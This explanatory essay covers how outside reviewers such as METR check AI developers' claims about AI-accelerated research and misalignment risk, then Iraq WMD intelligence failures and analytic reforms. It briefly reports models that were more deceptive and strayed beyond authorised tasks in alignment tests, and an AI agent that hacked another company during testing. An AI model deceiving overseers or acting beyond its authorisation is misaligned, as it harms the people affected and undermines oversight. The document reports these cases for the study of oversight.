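METR distrusted the staff survey partly because of an experiment it had run in 2025. It asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR's summary on the website of 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics education channel, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and outside experts had predicted a cut of 38–39%.

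After the experiment, the developers still estimated that AI had saved them about 20% of their time. By that estimate, a task that would have taken an hour without AI took 48 minutes with it, but it actually took about 71. The developers therefore misjudged both the size and the direction of the effect.

The slowdown was measured in a small group of developers using the tools of early 2025. In February 2026, METR described newer data suggesting that AI was by then speeding developers up more, but the estimates were uncertain because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without it. The original slowdown is therefore a poor guide to today's tools. The gap between how fast developers felt they worked and their measured speed is still a good reason to be careful with self-reports.

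The experiment is only indirect evidence against Anthropic's survey, because estimating how much time a tool saves is different from judging whether it could replace a colleague. But the second judgment seems harder, since employees have to imagine what the model could do in three months with better tools. METR was especially sceptical of such judgments from people who had spent little time with the model.

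METR still uses surveys, and in May 2026 it described one that was larger and more detailed than Anthropic's (METR, 2026). METR asked people how much AI increased the value of their work, what they used it for and how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The AI safety group Redwood Research wanted similar detail from Anthropic after the company reported large productivity gains from its Mythos model. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the group asked what the survey question had been and how long people had spent answering it.

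Measuring output instead of asking people has its own problems. By Anthropic's figures, its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, the METR researcher Thomas Kwa calculated from this that coding agents must have made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that a line of code was worth as much as before (Kwa 2026). If AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold increase in code is only a fourfold increase in work done. Some of Kwa's METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion. Claude had checked the calculations, but nobody other than Kwa had.

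### The August report and the new threshold

Anthropic changed its threshold in July 2026. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the new threshold has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect a rate of model improvement at least twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Second, the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

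A developer that rewrites its own threshold could easily make it harder to cross. But this change answered one of METR's objections, since research can double in speed without AI fully replacing anyone. It also gave outsiders something they could try to measure.

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) applied the new threshold. The company concluded that it had not yet doubled its pace, but SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, quotes it as being "less confident in this assessment" than before. METR saw a private version, which Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares with the public one:

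| | Public version | Private version |
|---|---|---|
| How much AI was speeding up research | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Central estimate just below 2, and more likely too high than too low |
| Whether the speed-up might exceed 2 | Not yet | "It seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |

METR calculated from figures in the private version that the pace had risen by a factor of 1.97, according to one leading indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, but readers could not tell whether that estimate was 1.2 or 1.97. A small change in method could have moved an estimate of 1.97 past the threshold.

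In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought the company could plausibly have crossed its threshold by then. The threshold is an early warning, so a developer can cross it before the risk is high. A developer that equated crossing the threshold with high risk would be tempted to deny having crossed it in order to defend its conclusion that the risk is low.

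Anthropic did publish unfavourable information in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company disclosed an unreleased model that appeared more powerful than Mythos. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it could have kept quiet, but notes that readers have to trust that it did not omit the worst ones.

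METR reviewed the misalignment estimate separately in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because they trusted Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. As in May, they accepted the company's conclusion but not its main reasons.

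### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of the speed of Anthropic's research was much more extensive than these reviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working on it full-time from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. It took no payment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, mostly to analyse the data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

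The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR compared how quickly the index had risen since October 2025 with its earlier rate:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
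| Including models from other developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times |

The 95% interval allows for uncertainty in each model's score, but not for the choice of models. METR thought most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, and would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3. One possible reason for the lower figure of 1.4 is that the index understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make the company's later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Some of the METR team did not share the majority's conclusion that the pace had about doubled.

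METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October. On that estimate, if the pace of research had doubled, it would have risen to only 1.2 times its original level without AI.

People who accept METR's figures can therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Someone who thinks AI alone must double the pace could say that AI has multiplied it by only 1.8. Someone who thinks the overall pace must double, mostly because of AI, would say that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Cotra reads the policy the second way and concluded on 6 November that the company appeared to have crossed it. She works at METR but was writing for herself, had no part in the assessment and had not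 seen the redacted evidence.

She also worked out how much AI would have to speed up individual researchers to double the overall pace. Progress depends on better algorithms as well as on computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, the algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Discovering them takes researchers' labour (L) and computing power for experiments (C). If both matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to:

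√(L × C)

With C unchanged, doubling or tripling that rate requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raised this to about 10 times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. She noted that her estimate was surprisingly close to the figure from informal polls, in which Anthropic's employees said AI made them about 12 times faster.

The match only weakly supports either number. METR treated the polls, in which staff voted with emoji reactions, as very loose evidence. Cotra's result also depends heavily on how much labour affects the rate of discovery. If that rate were proportional to the cube root of labour instead of the square root, the same calculation would give 8 to 27 times before any adjustment. She acknowledged that the true figure could be much higher or lower than 10.

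One reason to take METR's overall finding seriously is that the team does not seem to have wanted or assumed it. Mowshowitz writes that its members had not expected substantial acceleration. A checker who was sceptical until the data persuaded them provides better support than one who expected the result.

### What Anthropic removed, and its reasons

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can't examine most of what persuaded METR. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which of its findings depended on the redacted material.

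Anthropic's reason for the redactions is somewhat persuasive, because a detailed explanation of how one company doubled its pace could help its competitors do the same, which would make the risk worse. But withholding those details also suits Anthropic commercially, and outsiders can't tell which motive mattered more for a particular redaction. METR reported the reason without endorsing it, and said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

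According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

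METR's other work with Anthropic in 2026 took place on different terms. In September, for example, METR (2026) published a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 that relied mainly on information from Anthropic. These were the arrangements:

| Published | What METR could examine | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| May, review of automated research risk | Survey questions and other private documents | Veto or redact; it did neither |
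| September, evaluation of Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days of access to the model | Review and edit the summary, with METR approving the final text |
| October, review of misalignment risk | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto or redact; it did neither |
| November, assessment of research speed | Extensive internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information; it removed most of the key evidence |

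The number of redactions is a misleading measure of Anthropic's openness. The company removed nothing from the May and October reviews, for which it had provided less sensitive information, and a great deal from the assessment for which it had provided the most. The public still learned more from the assessment, including the estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled. A veto can also influence reviewers even if the company never uses it, because they may avoid criticisms that could prevent publication. The May review was severe, which suggests that this happened little, if at all, in that case.

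### The announcement of 10 November

In early November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, the company amended its share prospectus again to say that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

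A day earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in its system card that the model had not met the threshold, though the company was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's expected progress. The policy allows for this by counting a doubling that Anthropic observes or expects. The rule is sensible for an early warning, but it also lets the company choose when a forecast is firm enough to count.

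METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but the timing alone doesn't prove it. Anthropic already had the private estimate of just under 2 and had since gained more data from its newer models. The announcement also doesn't show that the February survey was wrong, because the survey concerned an older model and a different threshold.

The company's interests were also more complicated in November than in February. Announcing that AI has doubled the speed of research can be an admission under the safety policy and may alarm regulators, but it can also attract investors. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. A company can also face legal claims if its prospectus misleads investors, which is a reason to disclose bad news as well as good.

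### When a developer fails its own model

A developer's judgement of its own model can also delay the model's release. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

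OpenAI had made a similar decision earlier that year. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that it paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August, after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own tests. OpenAI's 2025 decision to raise its danger rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons also went against its commercial interest.

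These cases count against the idea that a developer will always find its models safe enough to release, but they are less informative about the models that developers do release. Suppose a company fails 60% of unsafe models and 2% of safe ones. When it fails a model, the likelihood ratio in favour of the model being unsafe is 60/2, or 30, which is strong evidence. When it passes one, the ratio in favour of the model being safe is only 98/40, or about 2.5. If an outside checker failed 95% of unsafe models and the same 2% of safe ones, a pass would have a ratio of 98/5, or about 20.

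OpenAI also had its own reasons to be cautious with GPT-6.1 Astra. In July, one of its AI agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing. X-Risk Daily reports that OpenAI responded in August by slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Releasing a deceptive model a few weeks later could have seriously damaged its reputation. Cancelling the release also did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Even so, cancelling a planned release costs more than writing a cautious report, and the tests clearly had some influence on the company.

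Outsiders know less about how OpenAI decided to shelve the model than about Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. Reports give the general type of failure, but not the wording of the standard, the model's scores or how close it came to passing. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard to the models it released before and after.

Even less evidence on this threshold is available for Google DeepMind. Its policy uses "critical capability levels", two of which concern AI that automates or accelerates machine learning research. The model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch, which put the chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by the end of 2027 at about 31%. That forecast depends partly on how Google DeepMind will judge its own models, so it could be wrong if the models improve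 faster or slower than FutureSearch expects, or if Google DeepMind interprets its thresholds differently.

Other developers have given outsiders some access. METR's home page lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Anthropic, among the companies with which it has piloted risk assessments. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about GPT-5 to confirm assumptions on which METR's evaluation depended. The answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, but they still came from the developer and could not replace inspecting the underlying records.

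The faults in Anthropic's survey became public because Anthropic shared the questions and allowed METR to publish the answers METR had found inadequate. METR's criticisms therefore do not show that Anthropic makes its threshold decisions less carefully than its competitors. A company that reports only "not reached" gives critics no questionnaire to examine, and its evidence might be better or worse than Anthropic's. Comparing the companies fairly would require each of them to show the same evaluator its threshold, its raw test results and any answers it changed after follow-up.

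## Intelligence agencies: circular reporting and attempts at independent review

Like AI developers, intelligence agencies often reach conclusions from evidence that outsiders can't examine. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, however, official inquiries in the United States and Britain obtained the agencies' reports and emails, questioned the people who wrote them, and published much of what they found. Their findings show how one source can come to look like several, and why people who doubted the source failed to stop others from relying on it.

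In October 2002 the American agencies concluded in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological and chemical weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. All three conclusions were wrong. In 2005 the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman, explained why. Its *Case Study* accepts that the agencies had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons and had hidden a large nuclear programme before 1991. But analysts came to presume that Iraq had the weapons, and began to demand proof that it did not.

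### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

The estimate's "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons was based mainly on reports that it was making them in mobile laboratories. Nearly all of these reports came from an Iraqi chemical engineer whom the Americans code-named Curveball. The German intelligence service questioned him and passed on the results, but would not let American officials interview him. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the Pentagon's human intelligence service turned his claims into almost 100 reports.

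The agencies' language became firmer as the reports accumulated. In December 2000 they cited "credible reporting from a single source" and cautioned that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 the CIA's weapons analysts had concluded that Iraq was still producing at least three biological agents. In September 2002 CIA director George Tenet told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production units.

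The estimate attributed the laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four:

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened to the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | The CIA withdrew them in May 2004 |
| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He took his claim back in October 2003 |
| A man linked to an Iraqi exile group | 1 | The Pentagon issued a notice in May 2002 that he was a fabricator |
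| A fourth source | 1 | The WMD Commission found this source problematic too |

Curveball supplied about 97% of the reports. The Pentagon's service had warned other agencies about the exile group's source five months before the estimate, but it had not withdrawn his report, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise which report it concerned. The source's claim still went into the estimate.

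Nobody had properly checked Curveball. The Pentagon's service considered itself a "conduit" and left validation to the analysts who read his reports. The analysts could judge whether the laboratories he described were technically possible, but not whether he had ever worked in one. The estimate called him "credible", which apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible. A policymaker would probably have taken it to mean that he was trustworthy.

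Much of Britain's agreement with the United States came from sharing a source, so it was weaker confirmation than it appeared. The Butler Review's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), by a committee of senior British politicians and officials, describes how Britain also received the mobile laboratory claims through a foreign service. In September 2002 a new informant described mobile fermentation equipment, supposedly for making a protein supplement. He was suspicious of its purpose but did not connect it with biological weapons. The British government nevertheless told the public that recent intelligence "confirms" that Iraq's military had developed mobile facilities. Every British assessment that Iraq was producing biological agents depended on the intelligence about these facilities.

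Curveball also influenced conclusions on subjects he had not reported on. One senior American analyst told the WMD Commission that the chemical weapons analysts had been coming to think Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. A reader of the estimate would have seen two findings that seemed to support each other, without knowing that one had helped produce the other.

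After the invasion, American forces found two trailers, and the CIA presented them as evidence of a hidden biological weapons programme. Officials showed photographs of the trailers to Curveball, who said some of the parts were similar to those he had described. He was therefore helping to authenticate evidence that seemed to confirm his own account. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the war, concluded that Iraq had almost certainly built the trailers to produce hydrogen.

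### Doubts that stopped inside the CIA

Some evidence had contradicted Curveball long before the war. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that satellite images showed a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly used. American analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive satellites. A CIA memorandum likewise cited years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden". A search cannot test a theory if finding a laboratory and failing to find one both count as support for it.

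According to the National Security Archive, only one American official had met Curveball, and that official had doubts about him. When they met in May 2000, Curveball appeared to have a hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had told the Americans that he spoke none. In autumn 2002, a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the foreign service, who called Curveball "crazy", worried that he was a fabricator, and warned that the service would publicly deny these doubts.

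On 19 December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director called a meeting to decide how far to trust Curveball. One of the division chief's senior staff argued that nobody had vetted him and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had been to the places he described. She added that he had become less helpful after securing the right to stay in his new country. A weapons analyst replied that his reports were detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The analyst also doubted that the staff member knew the reports well enough to judge them.

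The assistant sided with the analyst, whom he regarded as the "master" of the case. She knew Curveball's reports in the most detail, but her group had also built its conclusions on them. By deferring to her, he let the people who used the source decide whether it was reliable. In his written summary, he played down the objections and cited an "exhaustive review" that had found Curveball credible.

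The division chief said that he met the deputy director, John McLaughlin, and warned him before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations on 5 February 2003, and that he mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember any such meeting, and Tenet denied that they had discussed Curveball. The WMD Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard of the doubts in some form, but found that they became milder when they were written down and as they moved up the chain of command. It found no evidence that anyone told Powell about them, though he had spent days trying to remove weak claims from his speech.

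Part of the problem was that many people with doubts did not know how much depended on Curveball. The division chief at first thought the warning was "no big deal" because he assumed the agencies had other evidence. A Pentagon official who attended the preparations for Powell's speech knew that the exile group's source was a fabricator, but did not realise that one of the claims under discussion came from that source.

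The CIA was slow to abandon Curveball even after the war. Investigators learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and that he was abroad during a fatal accident he claimed to have witnessed in 1998. By October 2003, weapons analysts investigating in Iraq had concluded that his claims were false. Other analysts and CIA managers still supported him, and the agency withdrew his reports only after its officers finally questioned him in March 2004.

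### Uranium from Niger

The claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger is a clearer example of circular reporting. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA three reports about a supposed sale, one of which included the "verbatim text" of an agreement for 500 tons. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome documents about the same agreement. The documents were forgeries, and the CIA eventually concluded that the earlier reports had been based on them. Anyone who didn't know this could easily have taken the documents as new evidence supporting the reports.

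In October 2002, an analyst in the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research suspected that the documents were forged and alerted other agencies. The CIA officers who first received the documents had not kept copies, and the agency's weapons analysts obtained them only months later. Even then, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Niger Conclusions*, CIA and Pentagon analysts did not examine them carefully enough to notice obvious faults.

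When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received the documents, it quickly found misspelled words, forged signatures and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", although that day was a Friday. The IAEA announced the forgery on 7 March 2003 and the CIA agreed four days later (Arms Control Association, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*), the week before the invasion began.

Analysts interpreted new information to fit what they already believed, so it did not settle the argument. In February 2002 the CIA sent a former ambassador, Joseph Wilson, to Niger. A former prime minister there said he knew of no uranium contract with Iraq, but that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Wilson's trip made the original reports more credible to most analysts, while State Department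 analysts thought it supported their doubts.

Policymakers who asked for more information received the same claim again. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked why analysts thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. In its reply, the CIA cited reports of attempts to buy African uranium and did not mention the suspected forgery. The agency left it out again the following month when it answered a letter from Senator Carl Levin. The State Department's dissent on uranium had accidentally ended up in the October estimate's section on aluminium tubes, partly because the agencies had prepared the document in a hurry.

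In his January 2003 State of the Union address, President George W. Bush attributed the uranium claim to the British government. Listeners could reasonably have taken Britain's view as separate confirmation, and to some extent it may have been. The Butler Review found that Britain had intelligence from several sources about an Iraqi visit to Niger in 1999, and had not seen the forged documents when it made its assessment. The review judged the intelligence credible partly because uranium made up almost three-quarters of Niger's exports, which makes uranium a plausible reason for the visit but does not show that it was the actual reason.

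The Iraq Inquiry's *The search for WMD* reports that the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq tried to obtain uranium abroad after 1991. The group found only one offer of uranium, which Iraq had turned down because of sanctions. The British claim did not depend on the forgeries, but outsiders cannot tell how independent its sources were of one another.

### Influence without an order

Analysts told the WMD Commission that political pressure had never made them change a judgment, and the commission found no evidence that it had. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) questioned whether poor management and methods explained the errors, since the same managers and methods had produced more cautious estimates between 1998 and 2001. It also objected that the investigation had apparently not questioned the president, the vice-president or other senior officials. This omission matters because the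 president had appointed the people investigating intelligence that his own administration had used.

Curveball's reports answer part of the objection, since the estimates of biological weapons began to rise in 2000, soon after he started talking. They do not explain the new confidence about nuclear weapons, for which analysts relied mainly on aluminium tubes they thought Iraq wanted for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts dismissed the rocket explanation as a cover story.

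The Department of Energy correctly doubted that the tubes were for enrichment, but it still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, based on weaker evidence that included the uranium claim. One of its analysts denied that anyone had applied pressure, but admitted that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and contradict the main conclusion. Other analysts leaned towards worst-case judgments because American troops might soon face Iraq's weapons. This was a defensible way to protect soldiers, but the estimate included no mention of it. The users of a forecast can therefore influence its suppliers just by making clear what they are preparing to do.

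### What analysts must now disclose

American agencies introduced common standards for analysis in 2007 and, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, revised them in 2015 and 2023. The main directive, ICD 203, comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. Several of the requirements in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) address faults in the Iraq estimate:

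| What analysts should do | What this could have shown readers in 2002 |
|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources, including their access and motives | American interviewers had never questioned Curveball, who wanted asylum |
| Explain the causes of uncertainty | The figure for chemical stocks came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts |
| Separate evidence from assumptions | Analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding whatever searches failed to find |
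| Assess plausible alternatives | The aluminium tubes might be for rockets |
| Explain changes from earlier judgments | Curveball was the main reason why "could have" biological weapons became "has" |
| Tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies | The State Department doubted the uranium claim |

The directive also assigns numerical ranges to words of probability, such as 55–80% for "likely" and 80–95% for "very likely". Analysts must not put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because confidence describes the basis for the judgment. An analyst might think an event 60% likely with high confidence because good evidence points both ways, or with low confidence because there is hardly any evidence.

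A second directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), requires analysts to give an endnote for every source on which a judgment depends. They should cite the most original suitable version, which makes it easier to discover when several reports come from one document. They must also describe anything that affects a source's credibility, such as a possible motive to deceive.

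The most useful protection against double counting is a short summary of all the sources that states which matter most and which genuinely corroborate one another. For the mobile laboratories, it might have read, "About 100 of our 103 reports come from one man whom we have not interviewed, and one of the other three comes from a known fabricator." The directive strongly encourages such summaries but does not require them. It also instructs agencies to remove information about sources from public versions, so a public dossier could still make one source look like several.

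Disclosure also depends on what analysts know and believe. They cannot cite the original source if a foreign service conceals it, and an analyst who believes a wall is an Iraqi deception may not think it worth mentioning. ICD 203 therefore also provides for an ombuds, an official outside the normal analytic hierarchy to whom analysts can complain about bias or political influence. Analysts outside ODNI must normally try their own agency's procedures first, unless they believe those procedures would not keep the complaint confidential.

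### Team B, Israel's devil's advocates and the State Department

Governments have also assigned people to disagree with their intelligence agencies. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, allowed outside panels to examine the agency's evidence on Soviet forces. Critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, as it had when it forecast the growth of Soviet missile forces in the 1960s. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel on Soviet intentions, usually called Team B, whose members were known for their hawkish views. The panel concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking military superiority and preparing to fight and win a nuclear war.

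Several of the panel's judgments did not hold up. In *Team B: The Trillion-Dollar Experiment* (1993), Anne Hessing Cahn reported that the panel had expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, more than twice the actual 235. The panel also found no sign of a new Soviet non-acoustic system for detecting submarines, but suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Analysts in 2002 reasoned in much the same way about Iraqi laboratories they could not see. Pipes continued to defend the panel's account of Soviet military doctrine, which is harder to check than a count of bombers.

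Team B had access to secret evidence and did not answer to the CIA's analysts, but the way its members were chosen made its verdict uninformative. A panel of people who already think an estimate is too low will probably say so whether or not they are right. Its arguments might still be good, and readers should judge them separately. The WMD Commission wanted more formal challenges of this kind, but it saw the same flaw and said that contrarian groups should not always take a harder line.

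After Egypt and Syria's surprise attack in 1973, Israel's military intelligence directorate set up a small, permanent department to act as devil's advocate against the prevailing assessment. The department could send its papers directly to the head of the directorate and to senior decision-makers. Israeli press reports say that the department's head warned more than once in September 2023 that Hamas might be about to start a confrontation. The directorate still believed that Hamas did not want a major war, and the attack of 7 October surprised it.

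Too little of these papers is public to show whether they described anything like the actual attack, so they are weak evidence of good forecasting. They do suggest that sending warnings directly to senior officials does not ensure that those officials act. Readers may also discount a warning from people whose job is to disagree, but sincere dissent was not effective in this case either. The New York Times reported that an analyst in Israel's signals intelligence unit warned in July 2023 that a Hamas exercise closely followed a captured attack plan, and that a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

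The State Department's intelligence bureau had a different kind of independence. Its head reported to the Secretary of State instead of the CIA's director, and it was not created to disagree. In the 2002 estimate it found the evidence for a revived nuclear programme inadequate and called the African uranium claims "highly dubious". Its analysts also tended to stay on one subject longer than analysts elsewhere. The WMD Commission thought this helped build expertise, although it can also make people too attached to earlier judgments.

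The bureau's dissent may have helped keep the uranium claim out of Powell's speech. Bush included the claim in his State of the Union address, but Powell, to whom the bureau reported, left it out a week later. The Senate Intelligence Committee found no sign that anyone had tried to insert it. Other people also had doubts by then, so this does not prove that the bureau's dissent kept the claim out.

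The bureau did not keep Powell from relying on Curveball's claims. Its formal dissent concerned nuclear weapons, and the CIA had not given analysts at other agencies the messages about the difficulty of handling Curveball.

### Studies of accuracy and dissent

These cases became famous because they went wrong or caused disputes. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from the routine work of Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were very good at distinguishing events that happened from events that did not, and their forecasts were well calibrated. Their main fault was underconfidence, as they often gave probabilities closer to 50% than their accuracy justified.

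Barnes's findings count against the belief that intelligence analysts are usually wrong or overconfident. He had managed the division that produced the forecasts, which would have been a serious weakness if he had relied on his own opinion of its work, but he checked the forecasts against events. However, they came from one fairly small organisation and were less accurate on harder questions. Analysts who are accurate on average can also be disastrously wrong about a rare and important event.

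Laboratory research helps explain why appointing a devil's advocate may disappoint. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth and two colleagues, compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups in which someone was assigned to dissent. It reported that sincere dissent led people to produce more and better solutions. Assigned advocates were less effective even when they held the view they argued for. People may treat an assigned objection as a performance and not engage with it. But the experiment measured the quality of ideas in small groups, not the accuracy of forecasts, and organisations cannot produce a sincere dissenter on demand.

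Agencies also train analysts in structured techniques, such as listing several hypotheses and marking which evidence contradicts each one. A RAND review by Stephen Artner, Richard Girven and James Bruce (2016) found that American agencies had made little effort to test whether these techniques improved analysis. In a small sample of reports, those that used the techniques considered a wider range of outcomes. A wider range helps when analysts have settled on one explanation too early, but it does not show that their conclusions were more accurate.

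In one of the few direct tests, Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) gave intelligence analysts a problem with a calculable answer and asked some of them to use a well-known technique called analysis of competing hypotheses. That group was slightly less accurate than analysts untrained in it. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, reduced the average error by 61%. Averaging would have done little to correct the errors Curveball caused, though, because his claims misled all the analysts in the same direction.

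### Access, independence and a duty to answer

In September 2002, Brian Jones, a British defence intelligence analyst, objected that the government's dossier on Iraq was too certain about chemical weapons. His superiors overruled him because of a new report so sensitive that the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS) would not show it to him or his staff. The Butler Review concluded that Jones had been right to object and that experts in his department should have seen the report.

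The Iraq Inquiry records that SIS withdrew this reporting in July 2003, after the supposed original source denied having provided the information. The Inquiry also quotes a finding that keeping the report secret deprived SIS itself of expertise that could have helped it assess the new source. If Jones's staff had seen the report, they might still have accepted it, but they would have had the chance to notice what was wrong with it.

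The CIA's weapons analysts knew of Curveball's erratic behaviour and still trusted him, so access to information about a source was not enough by itself. The people who took the warnings most seriously worked in another part of the agency and had not based their own conclusions on his reports. Separate management also has limits. The Department of Energy rejected the main evidence for a nuclear programme but still accepted the conclusion. As a further protection, the Butler Review suggested that the chair of Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee should be someone "demonstrably beyond influence" and probably in their last job. Someone who does not need another promotion has less reason to please ministers.

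Neither country required its intelligence agencies to answer a dissenter's argument. At the December 2002 meeting, the CIA officer objected that the corroborating evidence showed only where Curveball had been. A written reply would have had to identify evidence of what he had seen there, and there was very little. Instead, the summary listed reasons to believe him, and the officer recalled a senior official telling her that she was not qualified to judge. ICD 203 now says that agencies should fully consider significant differences and bring them to readers' attention, but it does not require the majority to explain in writing why it rejects a dissent.

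These conclusions come mostly from studies of failures, which can make dissenters look more reliable than they are. Suppose an agency makes 100 assessments and 10 are wrong. A dissenter objects to 8 of the wrong ones and 27 of the right ones. An inquiry that studies only the 10 failures will find 8 correct warnings that the agency ignored. But across all 100 assessments, only 8 of the dissenter's 35 objections (23%) were correct.

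The objections are still useful, because an assessment that the dissenter challenges has a 23% chance of being wrong, compared with 3% (2 out of 65) for one that the dissenter accepts. That difference justifies rechecking the evidence, but not automatically changing the conclusion. To learn how good real dissenters are, agencies would have to record and later score every objection, including those to assessments that turned out to be right.

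## Field tests of independence in auditing, credit rating and budget forecasting

Inquiries into intelligence failures can show that a check was weak, but not what would have happened with a different check. Researchers in a few other fields have studied this by comparing organisations that changed who chose, paid or supplied the experts with similar ones that did not. The strongest evidence comes from a randomised trial of pollution audits in western India.

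### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

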